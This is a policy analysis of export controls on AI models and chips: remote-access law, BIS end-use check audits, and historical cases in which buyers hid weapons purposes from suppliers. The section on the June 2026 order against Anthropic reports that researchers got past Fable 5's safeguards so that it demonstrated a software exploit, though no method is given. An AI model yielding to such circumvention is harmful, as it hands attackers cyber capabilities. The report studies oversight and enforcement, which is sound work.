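Published material is the main exception. Brockmann writes that public-domain software and information and basic scientific research are generally exempt from control. Open-weight models would seem to qualify. The American rules on US persons still apply, because they govern what people do rather than what they use. CSET points out that they hold even for open-source software and published research. An American engineer who runs a freely downloaded model to help somebody make a biological weapon breaks the law, although the download was legal. The rules mostly do not reach a foreign engineer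 who does the same abroad.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the US export control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Even in force, the rule would have done little to prevent relabeling, because the drone firm can get the answers it wants without possessing the weights.

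### Does remote access count as an export?

When a customer abroad queries a model on an American server, the model stays on that server, so it is an open legal question whether anything has been exported. If nothing has, catch-all clauses do not cover most of the AI business.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated remote use of software or computing power as a service outside its rules, so long as the user could not download the software and received no code or controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to AI. Under the regulations, a company can export technology by "releasing" it to a foreigner, but BIS said in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology itself, so potential access is not enough. Somebody who uses a model over the internet never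 sees its weights, architecture or source code.

The government could argue that a model's replies partly reveal the underlying technology, because a competitor can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay questions this argument by comparing the replies to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

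Treating a model's outputs as the export fits relabeling better. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its outputs, and on any access to it. The weights never leave the provider's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the provider's own foreign employees. Outputs do reach the customer, and one that contains information necessary to develop or use an item covered by the regulations may itself be technology, in which case sending it abroad would be an export. On this view, the provider exports something when the model explains to the drone firm how to release a load in flight, not when the firm opens an account. The legal question would then be about the answers that could contribute to harm, but regulators or providers would have to examine answers one at a time, and a great many repeat what is in published textbooks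 and so might be exempt.

Congress has considered settling the matter by statute. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still pending at the end of June. It would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, including through a cloud service, if the department determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access includes access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but the standard for criminal liability would not change.

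If the word "negligent" applies to the provider, a company that failed to ask obvious questions could face civil penalties even if it had not deliberately avoided any facts, so providers would have less incentive to avoid asking. The wording is unclear, however, because the definition describes access by a foreign person, and "negligent" might refer to the customer's state of mind.

### Chips, where the rules have gone further

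The Commerce Department has been more willing to apply end-use rules to the chips used to train models. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned in a policy statement that sellers may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data-centre company. This applies if the seller knows that the company will use the chips to train a model for a customer based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who support such training may also need a licence.

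The statement created no new rule, but it shows that a chip seller would have to know who the data centre's customer is, what that customer is training, and what somebody will eventually do with the result. A data centre can truthfully say that it rents computers to a software company, and few chip sellers could find out more than that.

BIS removed the hardest part of this chain in November 2026. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a party now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant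 to stop companies from getting round the restrictions on shipping chips by renting chips in third countries.

BIS calls this an end-use control, but the customer's purpose no longer matters, only where the customer is based and how much computing power it gets. Both are easier to check than a purpose, but the rule does not cover a weapons maker based elsewhere, and a front company with a parent in Dubai or London would have to be identified as a front before the rule applied. Wiley notes that the rule narrows but does not fully overturn the bureau's old position on remote access. The new licence requirement applies to advanced chips, so the position of a foreign customer who only asks a model questions is as uncertain as before.

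### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In mid-2026 the Commerce Department applied catch-all controls to AI models themselves. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's policy as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, under a framework that was still unpublished in October. The policy began with an executive order on 2 June, which set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before advanced models are released. A week later Anthropic released two such models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected cyber-defence partners.

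On 12 June Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for all users.

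The order was issued because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding minor. It reported that the method had led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. It also said that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order withheld very little from foreign attackers, who could have used one of the other models.

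The legal basis was unusual too. Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and the rule on military intelligence. That rule covers only certain countries, as the table shows, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and for any purpose. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. Just Security also considers the letter's breadth new, though it regards this type of letter as familiar. Lutnick also assumed that access to a model is an export, which the House had thought would take a new law to establish.

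Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

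The episode is strong evidence that export law can reach AI models, since one letter took two of them off the market within hours, but it is much weaker evidence that the law can stop relabeling. An ordinary "is informed" letter names the customer that is lying to the company. This one named no customer and left Anthropic to work out which of its users were foreign. Anthropic could not do so, and even a provider that could would have checked only nationality. The drone firm could have passed that check by having an American consultancy open the account.

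## How much do government end-use checks catch?

When a seller has only the buyer's word for the end use, a government can send officials to visit the foreign buyer. These end-use checks happen either before the goods leave (pre-license checks) or after they arrive (post-shipment verifications). BIS completes well over a thousand checks a year on dual-use goods, and government auditors published two detailed reports on these checks in 2026.

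### From shipping records to a site visit

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers goods that might reach Russia and Belarus, divides a check into five steps. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and proposes some of them for a check. The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and officials arrange a date through the US embassy. This notice is often unavoidable, because American officials have no right to enter a foreign warehouse without permission, but it gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

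An export control officer, usually one posted abroad, then visits the site to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as intended, and collects evidence. The specialist records the findings and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The last step, follow-up, depends on the rating.

| Rating | Meaning | Follow-up that BIS expects | Checks related to Russia and Belarus, fiscal 2022 and 2023 |
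|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations | None | 544 |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a breach, such as diversion or unauthorised use | Watch list and an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Watch list and, in some cases, nomination to the Unverified List | 94 |

The watch list flags companies for closer screening when they next seek a licence. The Unverified List names foreign companies whose legitimacy officials could not confirm, and exports to them face tighter restrictions.

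An "unverified" rating can go to an honest manufacturer that keeps visitors out to protect its trade secrets, or to a front company with no premises to visit. The auditors describe a buyer, supposedly based in Hong Kong, that ignored the request for a check and turned out to have no location there. The visiting officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

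According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, made before shipment, and the other 1,786 came after the goods had left. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 560 applications. Most checks come after shipment partly because many exports need no licence, so BIS has no application to hold up while it investigates. But a check after shipment cannot stop that shipment. If inspectors find an empty warehouse, BIS can at most pursue the people responsible and make the next purchase harder.

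Few people do these checks. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad, plus two agents who travelled from the United States to countries the officers did not cover. BIS recorded 2,988 checks worldwide over the two years. If the officers made 88% of them, as they did in 2025, each made about 120 a year, or one every two working days, including travel and paperwork. Congress has since provided money for more officers.

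### One export in 14,600

The second audit, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), came out in June and covers China and Hong Kong. American companies sent 9,349,553 exports there between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and BIS selected 642 for a post-shipment verification. The audit describes this as less than 1% of exports, but the share is far smaller, at about 0.007%, or one export in 14,600. The rate ranged from one in about 33,000 in 2022 to one in 8,000 in 2023.

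If BIS picked shipments at random, each one would have a 1 in 14,600 chance of being checked. Someone who diverted 1,000 shipments would then face about a 7% chance of any check at all, since the probability that all of them escape is (1 − 1/14,600)^1,000, or about 0.93. It would take around 10,000 shipments to bring the chance of a check up to a half. Ten times as many checks would raise the chance for 1,000 shipments from 7% to about a half, but would need something like ten times the staff.

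BIS does not choose its checks at random, so the 7% is an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's risk. When the earlier audit compared BIS's checks with total exports, BIS objected that other agencies regulate many exports and that others, such as farm products, carry too little risk to justify a visit. Counting shipments also gives a $3,000 box of parts the same weight as a container of AI servers.

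Targeting can greatly change the odds that a shipment is checked. If officials could dismiss 99% of exports to China as harmless and chose their 642 checks at random from the remaining 93,000 or so, they would check one in 146 of those. A diverter whose shipments all fell in the suspicious group would face a 7% risk of at least one check after ten shipments, and near certainty after 1,000. But a diverter whose shipments looked like the harmless 99% would face no risk. Diverters use false labels to try to make their shipments look harmless, so that officials exclude them before choosing which shipments to check.

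Sending the goods through a third country has a similar effect. A server whose paperwork lists Malaysia but which ends up in China is not counted among the 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong. Because BIS refuses licences for high-risk goods to Russia and Belarus as a matter of policy, its specialists look instead for shipments that might reach those countries through other countries. They have to find these shipments among all the ordinary trade of the countries in between.

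### How well BIS chooses, and what it does afterwards

How much targeting helps depends on how BIS chooses its checks, and the audit on Russia and Belarus found weaknesses in that process. Auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose the checks and found that most did not know or use the guidelines that define a high-risk transaction. One specialist searched records from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. They worked through millions of shipping records using manual searches and spreadsheets because their computer systems could not rank transactions by risk or alert them to red flags. Nobody recorded why they had chosen one shipment over another, so BIS could not determine which methods found the most violations.

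The specialists may still have chosen well. An experienced analyst may know which trading companies in Dubai deserve a visit without consulting a guideline, and intelligence agencies supply some of the names. But BIS cannot show that its choices are much better than chance, and the auditors concluded that it had no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance. Their office had found many of the same faults in a 2020 audit. BIS then wrote guides for its staff, but they covered only how to enter data.

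Of the 642 checks on China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open in BIS's case system. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million in total. BIS's rules give specialists ten days to submit a favorable result for closure and five days for any other. Yet half of the remaining 76 checks had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. BIS managers learned of these problems only from the auditors, since the case system cannot send reminders about overdue checks.

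In 13 of the late cases, BIS had not put Chinese companies with bad results on its watch list, so those companies could have kept buying American goods without the extra screening. In five, nobody had opened an investigative lead. Officials also could not complete 94 checks related to Russia and Belarus, and BIS promptly added the companies to the watch list in only 26 of those cases. In one case it took 706 days, which is more than enough time for a front company to open, trade and close.

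BIS accepted both recommendations on China and Hong Kong and four of six on Russia and Belarus. It refused to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that staff would rush visits to meet a fixed number. The worry is reasonable, because an officer who needs ten more checks by September will be tempted to visit ten cooperative companies near the embassy. The auditors answered that BIS already sets annual targets for checks, so its staff already face this pressure even though BIS hasn't calculated how many checks it needs.

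### Why the failure rate is not the rate of diversion

Almost 20% of the checks related to Russia and Belarus were not favorable, which BIS said demonstrated that they were effective. That figure combines the 5.6% of the 676 checks in which officials found signs of a breach with the 13.9% that they could not finish. Some of the companies in the second group were probably fronts, and putting them on a list may well have been useful, but officials did not detect a diversion in those checks.

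The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defence items that American companies sell abroad under the department's arms regulations. In fiscal 2025 it closed more than 350 cases and found 27% of them unfavorable. The most common cause was a refusal to cooperate. BIS would normally call such a case unverified, so the 27% is more comparable to BIS's combined figure of almost 20% than to the 5.6%.

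Officials choose Blue Lantern cases because they look risky, and they count a buyer's refusal to cooperate as unfavorable even if nothing was diverted. The unfavorable rate of around a quarter is therefore not an estimate of the share of all American arms exports that are diverted. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sales, 20 are diversions. Officials visit the 50 most suspicious buyers, who include ten of the diverters and four honest companies that refuse to let them in. The programme would report 28% of its cases as unfavorable, although the true rate of diversion is 2% and it has missed half of the diverters.

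The failure rate can also understate diversion, because officials will give favorable ratings to diverters who know how to stage a convincing visit. A rising failure rate is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from better targeting, more diversion, or less patience with companies that are slow to respond.

BIS could estimate how common diversion is by checking a random sample. If it chose 300 checks a year at random from the high-risk goods it controls, and none of them found a diversion, it could say with 95% confidence that diversion of the kind a visit can detect affected less than about 1% of those goods. This would take up a sixth of its current visits, and most of them would be to honest companies. An agency with so few officers has an understandable reason not to do this, but without some such sample nobody can say what share of diversions the checks catch.

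### The Supermicro case

The largest known chip-smuggling case shows how a determined buyer can get around an end-use visit. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian maker of AI servers: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant.

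*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises an indictment whose claims were all allegations at the time. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for the company's own use. The servers contained advanced Nvidia chips, which need a licence for export to China, and nobody had one. Many of the servers went from the United States to Supermicro's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False documents named Company-1 as the end user.

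Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that in fiscal 2025, which includes those weeks, US export controls ensured that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern".

As the orders grew, Supermicro's own compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The compliance staff were right to check this, because a company that buys more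 servers than it has room for is probably not the end user. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors say that an auditor who should have been at one inspection was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense.

The defendants and their associates allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers for a company audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say they had staged thousands of these replicas in all, while the real servers were already in China.

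Then the Commerce Department arranged a post-shipment verification for December. Prosecutors say that Sun and a broker prepared by unpacking some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacking the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

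On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027. The plea admits the offences, though not necessarily every detail in the indictment, and it proves nothing against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or Chang, who has not appeared in court.

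The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that an investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, or that Supermicro had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. The second finding is compatible with the prosecutors' allegations, because the buyer on paper was Company-1. Supermicro did dismiss some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

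In 2024, after Supermicro's outside auditor resigned, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions as part of an internal investigation and found no sign that anybody at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. If the prosecutors' dates are right, the scheme was running at the time. The sample was small, and a reviewer who relies on paperwork will find little wrong if the conspirators have forged it.

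It is unclear whether the government's check failed in this case. Prosecutors call the December staging "an attempt" to pass the inspection and do not give its result. They brought charges only three months later, so investigators may well have been suspicious before the officer arrived. The case is better evidence about the company's own checks, which flagged a problem before people inside the company allegedly undermined them. Export control relies on the seller to question the buyer, and this safeguard fails if a senior person at the seller is working for the buyer's side.

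### What a visit can prove

A successful visit shows only that an object was in a certain place on a certain day, and only if the officer identifies the object correctly. Serial numbers are weak evidence of identity because a label can be loosened with a hair dryer and moved to another machine. An officer who had asked to switch on a few of Company-1's servers would have learned more, because the dummies did not work. More elaborate technical checks on chips are also possible.

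An object's use is harder to establish than its presence. If Company-1 had kept every server and had been renting them to a missile designer, an officer would have found the right machines, with the right labels, in the right building, but could not have told by looking at them what they were computing. A machine tool is a little easier to check because an officer can look at the parts it makes, but the factory can make tractor parts on the day of the visit and something else the day after.

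A check can be worth making even if a clever buyer could pass it, because deception costs money and leaves evidence. Somebody had to obtain thousands of imitation servers, rent a warehouse for them and forge leases, and every person who knew could have talked. Smaller smugglers might not manage a deception like this. Because of the visit, Sun was also filmed and made what prosecutors say were false statements to a federal officer.

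The drone firm that pretends to survey crops would face almost none of these difficulties. It has bought only AI answers, so an officer can't expose the deception by counting goods, and the firm can show its crop surveys while the weapons work goes on in another building.

An officer could still learn whether the customer exists. A visit would expose the consultancy fronting for the firm if it had no office, staff or agricultural clients, like the Hong Kong buyer with no location in Hong Kong. This part of an end-use check doesn't require a physical item to inspect, and it is most useful before the sale. It is also the part BIS does least, accounting for 54 of 1,840 visits.

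## How have buyers hidden a weapons purpose from suppliers?

Because officials visit so few buyers before a sale, a dishonest buyer usually has to deceive only the supplier. Seven cases, ranging from a Libyan poison-gas plant in the 1980s to orders for AI servers in 2023 and 2024, show how buyers have done this. The evidence comes from court records, official inquiries and press investigations. In the three most recent cases, the rules restricted who could receive the goods, so nobody had to prove which weapon, if any, the goods were for.

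### A medicine factory in Hong Kong

In the 1980s Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta with the help of Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company. TIME's *West Germany The Wages of Death* reports that the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, accepted the $150 million contract in 1984, supposedly for pharmaceuticals and insecticides, and set up a dummy company in Hong Kong to handle it.

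Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, pieced together from press reports how the cover worked. Imhausen ran two projects with the same name, Pharma 150. One was at Rabta and the other was a real factory on an industrial estate in Hong Kong, so a supplier checking an order for Pharma 150 could have gone to Hong Kong and found a building site.

The buyers gave other suppliers different explanations. Salzgitter Industriebau, a state-owned engineering company, said it had delivered pipes and electrical equipment for a drug plant in Hong Kong. Toshiba supplied a power station, believing that the Libyans were building a desalination plant. Several German building companies thought they were supplying a metalworks. Their orders came from businessman Ihsan Barbouti's company, IBI, which had many branches that were only mailing addresses. Because the work was divided among many companies,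 each false purpose had to be plausible only for the goods that one supplier sold.

The shipping papers were also false. In February 1986 the freighter *Wilhelm Schulte* left Hamburg with Hong Kong as its stated destination. It loaded chemicals in Antwerp and is believed to have taken them to Tripoli. Jozef Gedopt, an Antwerp trader, allegedly falsified the freight documents at Barbouti's request.

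The suppliers' changing accounts make it hard to establish what they knew. Salzgitter at first denied having drawn up plans for Rabta, but Zanders reports that it had held several meetings with Imhausen about construction in Libya. Eugen Lang, Imhausen's chief chemist, initially said he had known nothing until the American press broke the story in 1989. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*, he later confessed to having known since 1986 and gave up his 225,000-mark bonus. His co-defendant Rüdiger Berndt still maintained that he had believed the Hong Kong drug factory was real. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* reports that Lang received 16 months in jail and Berndt a suspended sentence.

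Reports differ on what the owner, Hippenstiel-Imhausen, confessed to. TIME reports that he admitted realising, soon after he took the contract, that the plant was for nerve gas. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reports that he pleaded guilty only to export and tax offences, and maintained that the plant was for medicines. Claiming ignorance was the best defence available to all of these people, so their early statements are weak evidence of what they knew.

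West Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung, 1989) gave parliament a dated list of the warnings it had received. In July 1985, its embassy in Moscow passed on a report that specialists involved in Imhausen's project had doubts about it because the customer wanted glass pipes instead of steel ones and was keeping the site secret. The report named Libya as the real destination. Two weeks later, the foreign intelligence service replied that glass pipes were no sign of chemical weapons and that many German companies could build such a plant. The service may have been right about the pipes, but a drug company has little reason to hide its factory's location from the people designing it.

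The licensing office also checked the report and found that Imhausen had never applied for an export licence, even for Hong Kong. This didn't show whether the report was true, since a company evading export controls doesn't apply for licences.

Investigators made progress only after July 1988, when an allied intelligence service named Imhausen, its Hong Kong company and IBI. That December an informant supplied boxes of business papers about Pharma 150. The papers listed goods such as windows and wall panels, which needed no licence, and investigators could not tell from a first reading where the project was. In January 1989 customs auditors examined Imhausen's books and found that it had sold plans and know-how to Hong Kong for 32.4 million marks, a small fraction of the $150 million that TIME gives for the whole contract. The books matched the cover story, and the auditors, who had little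 else to compare them with, found no evidence that anything had gone on to Libya.

The West German government (Bundesregierung) argued that its officials lacked the information to catch every sensitive item among about 15 million export consignments a year, though it accepted that pooling what they had would probably have led to earlier action. In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, US senator Jesse Helms (1989) accused German officials of ignoring the warnings because they knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. Both were arguing a case, but it is hard to blame a lack of information alone, because the government had a single report containing Imhausen's name, the Hong Kong story and the word "Libya" more than three years before it audited the company.

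### Switches for a hospital in Soweto

Asher Karni, an electronics trader in Cape Town, wanted triggered spark gaps, which are high-speed electrical switches small enough to fit in a raincoat pocket. Hospitals use them in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate nuclear weapons. American exporters needed a licence to send the switches to Pakistan, but not to send them to South Africa for medical use.

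The U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators* (2005) describes the case. In June 2003 Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad, asked Karni to buy spark gaps for a customer in Pakistan. Karni approached the French sales representative of the manufacturer, PerkinElmer, who told him that he would need an American licence and would have to certify that the spark gaps would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use. Karni then declined to pursue the order.

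Khan persuaded Karni to try again. Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) quotes an email in which Khan suggested "any other source" and offered end-user information for a "genuinely medical requirement". Nine hours later Karni replied, "WILL DO." He ordered 200 switches through a broker in New Jersey, and his office named Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto as the end user. PerkinElmer now had an order from an American company, and the French office that had asked for the certificate was no longer handling the sale.

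A phone call to the hospital would probably have exposed the cover story. Hospital staff told Mother Jones they had never bought anything from Karni and had acquired their first lithotripter only in November 2004, more than a year after the order. The order was also unusually large. PerkinElmer's spokesman said customers most often order five or six switches, because each one lasts hundreds of thousands of pulses.

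Sales of these switches to Iraqi hospitals in the 1990s had stronger safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed how each switch was used, and Iraq had to return the old one to get a new one. Karni could not have met that condition because he had no worn-out switches to return.

In July 2003 an anonymous source told American agents about the order. PerkinElmer agreed to disable the switches and ship them, and agents tracked the first 66 from the United States through South Africa and the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. Karni pleaded guilty in September 2004 and received 36 months in prison, below the guideline range of 87 to 108 months, because he had helped the government. Khan, whom a grand jury indicted in 2005, claimed that someone else had ordered the equipment in his name.

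Seema Gahlaut, who studied export controls at the University of Georgia, told Mother Jones there was a "fifty-fifty chance" that nobody would have discovered Karni's deals without the tip. Her estimate was a guess, but the paperwork had caused no trouble before the tip.

### A gun barrel and a centrifuge in pieces

A buyer can order a product in parts if the finished product would be too hard to explain. In the late 1980s Iraq did this with Project Babylon, a "supergun" designed by the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull. The barrel was to be about 150 metres long, with a bore of one metre. The British steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters received an order for the barrel sections, described as pipes for a petrochemical plant. Another British company, Walter Somers, made tubes for a smaller prototype, and companies elsewhere in Europe made other parts.

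A thick steel tube a metre wide looks much like high-pressure pipe, especially to a company that hasn't seen the gun's breech. Walter Somers still became suspicious, and in 1988 the company contacted Sir Hal Miller, a member of parliament, who alerted officials. The Department of Trade and Industry told the companies that they needed no export licence. In April 1990 British customs officers seized eight barrel sections at Teesport, but the other 44 had already left the country.

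The network run by A.Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and was not related to Karni's customer, divided its work among several countries. Libya wanted thousands of centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. B.S.A. Tahir, a businessman who worked with Khan, arranged for SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company, to make 14 types of aluminium component. Malaysian police reported in 2004 that the buyer on paper was a company in Dubai and that SCOPE believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss engineer from the network supervised production at the factory and told the machinists what to make, so they had little reason to ask what the parts were for.

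The IAEA concluded that a gas-piping system being built in South Africa was also intended for Libya, the Arms Control Association reports. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, admitted advising the Libyans on piping for an enrichment plant, but according to DW's *Nuclear Advice*, the prosecutor said Lerch had not been a member of Khan's network. A buyer who splits up a project can therefore use specialists who know what their own part is for but not who else is involved.

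In October 2003, according to Mother Jones, American, Italian and British agents intercepted the German freighter *BBC China* in the Mediterranean and found enrichment parts bound for Libya. The boxes from Malaysia had SCOPE's name on them. Intelligence services had been watching the network, but the factory had apparently noticed nothing.

Both projects had to order physical objects with exact dimensions from each supplier. An expert who saw the drawing of a centrifuge part might have recognised it, and somebody at Walter Somers evidently did recognise a gun barrel. A customer can reveal much less to an AI model by asking about a general method and withholding the dimensions.

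### A military university under another name

Some buyers describe the goods and their use accurately and lie only about who they are. Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing computer chips. In February 2015, the US government put one of its users, China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), on the Entity List. The university had used American parts to build the TianHe supercomputers, which officials believed were used for nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias for the university.

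The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 exports to CSCC between September 2015 and September 2020, worth $45.3 million. CSCC had been a customer since 2002, so the name predated the listing and became useful for evading it once the buyer's real name was banned.

It was not a good disguise. Cadence's database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which does not exist, while 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Many people at the company also had direct evidence of who the customer was:

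| Who at Cadence | What they saw or wrote |
|---|---|
| Sales staff in China | Prepared training invitations for CSCC's people that named NUDT; one warned colleagues in May 2015 to be careful what they called the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive" |
| Technicians | Worked on Cadence hardware at what one of them called a "military based campus" |
| A regional vice president | Told a colleague in 2016 that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer |
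| A credit manager | Noted in April 2020 that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese |

The credit manager's discovery should have been alarming, because a company that buys tens of millions of dollars' worth of chip-design tools normally leaves some public trace. A finance executive treated it as a credit question and suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

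According to the criminal charge in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, certain employees in China concealed the real destination from Cadence's export compliance staff. Some of the people involved in the sales earned commissions. The alias would probably not have deceived the technicians who visited the campus, but it gave a compliance officer in California a name that was not on any restricted-party list.

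Cadence's American lawyers found the warning signs in September 2020, when they began checking customers more closely after a change in the rules on military end users. They stopped sales to CSCC. Cadence then let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer, after confirming that Phytium was a separate legal company. But employees already knew that Phytium shared personnel with CSCC, and one described the two as "the same customer". Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium before stopping that business too in March 2021.

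The U.S. Department of Justice announced the settlement in July 2025 in *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The total payment is about three times the value of the exports to CSCC. The Commerce Department's penalty was $95.3 million, half of which Cadence could offset by paying the criminal fine.

Cadence's records also show that one safeguard, the licence keys needed to run its software, worked fairly well. Between 2016 and 2021, three other companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, downloaded Cadence software after Cadence had cut them off, but they never received the keys for most of these downloads.

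### A Huawei chip ordered by another company

Cadence could have identified its customer from its own files, but TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, had less information about its customer. American rules have in effect barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyzes electronics, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made.

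TSMC notified the US government. The chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying that company. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei, but the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

As a contract manufacturer, TSMC received the design of the entire chip, so it knew far more about its product than Sheffield Forgemasters knew about the gun. The design showed what the chip could do but not who would end up with it. TSMC perhaps had one technical clue, because it had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei before the ban and could have compared the two designs. The United States later tried to address this problem by requiring chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted.

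### The orders from Thailand

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The case is unusual because the suppliers' checks stopped the sale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* sets out the allegations, which were untested in court when published.

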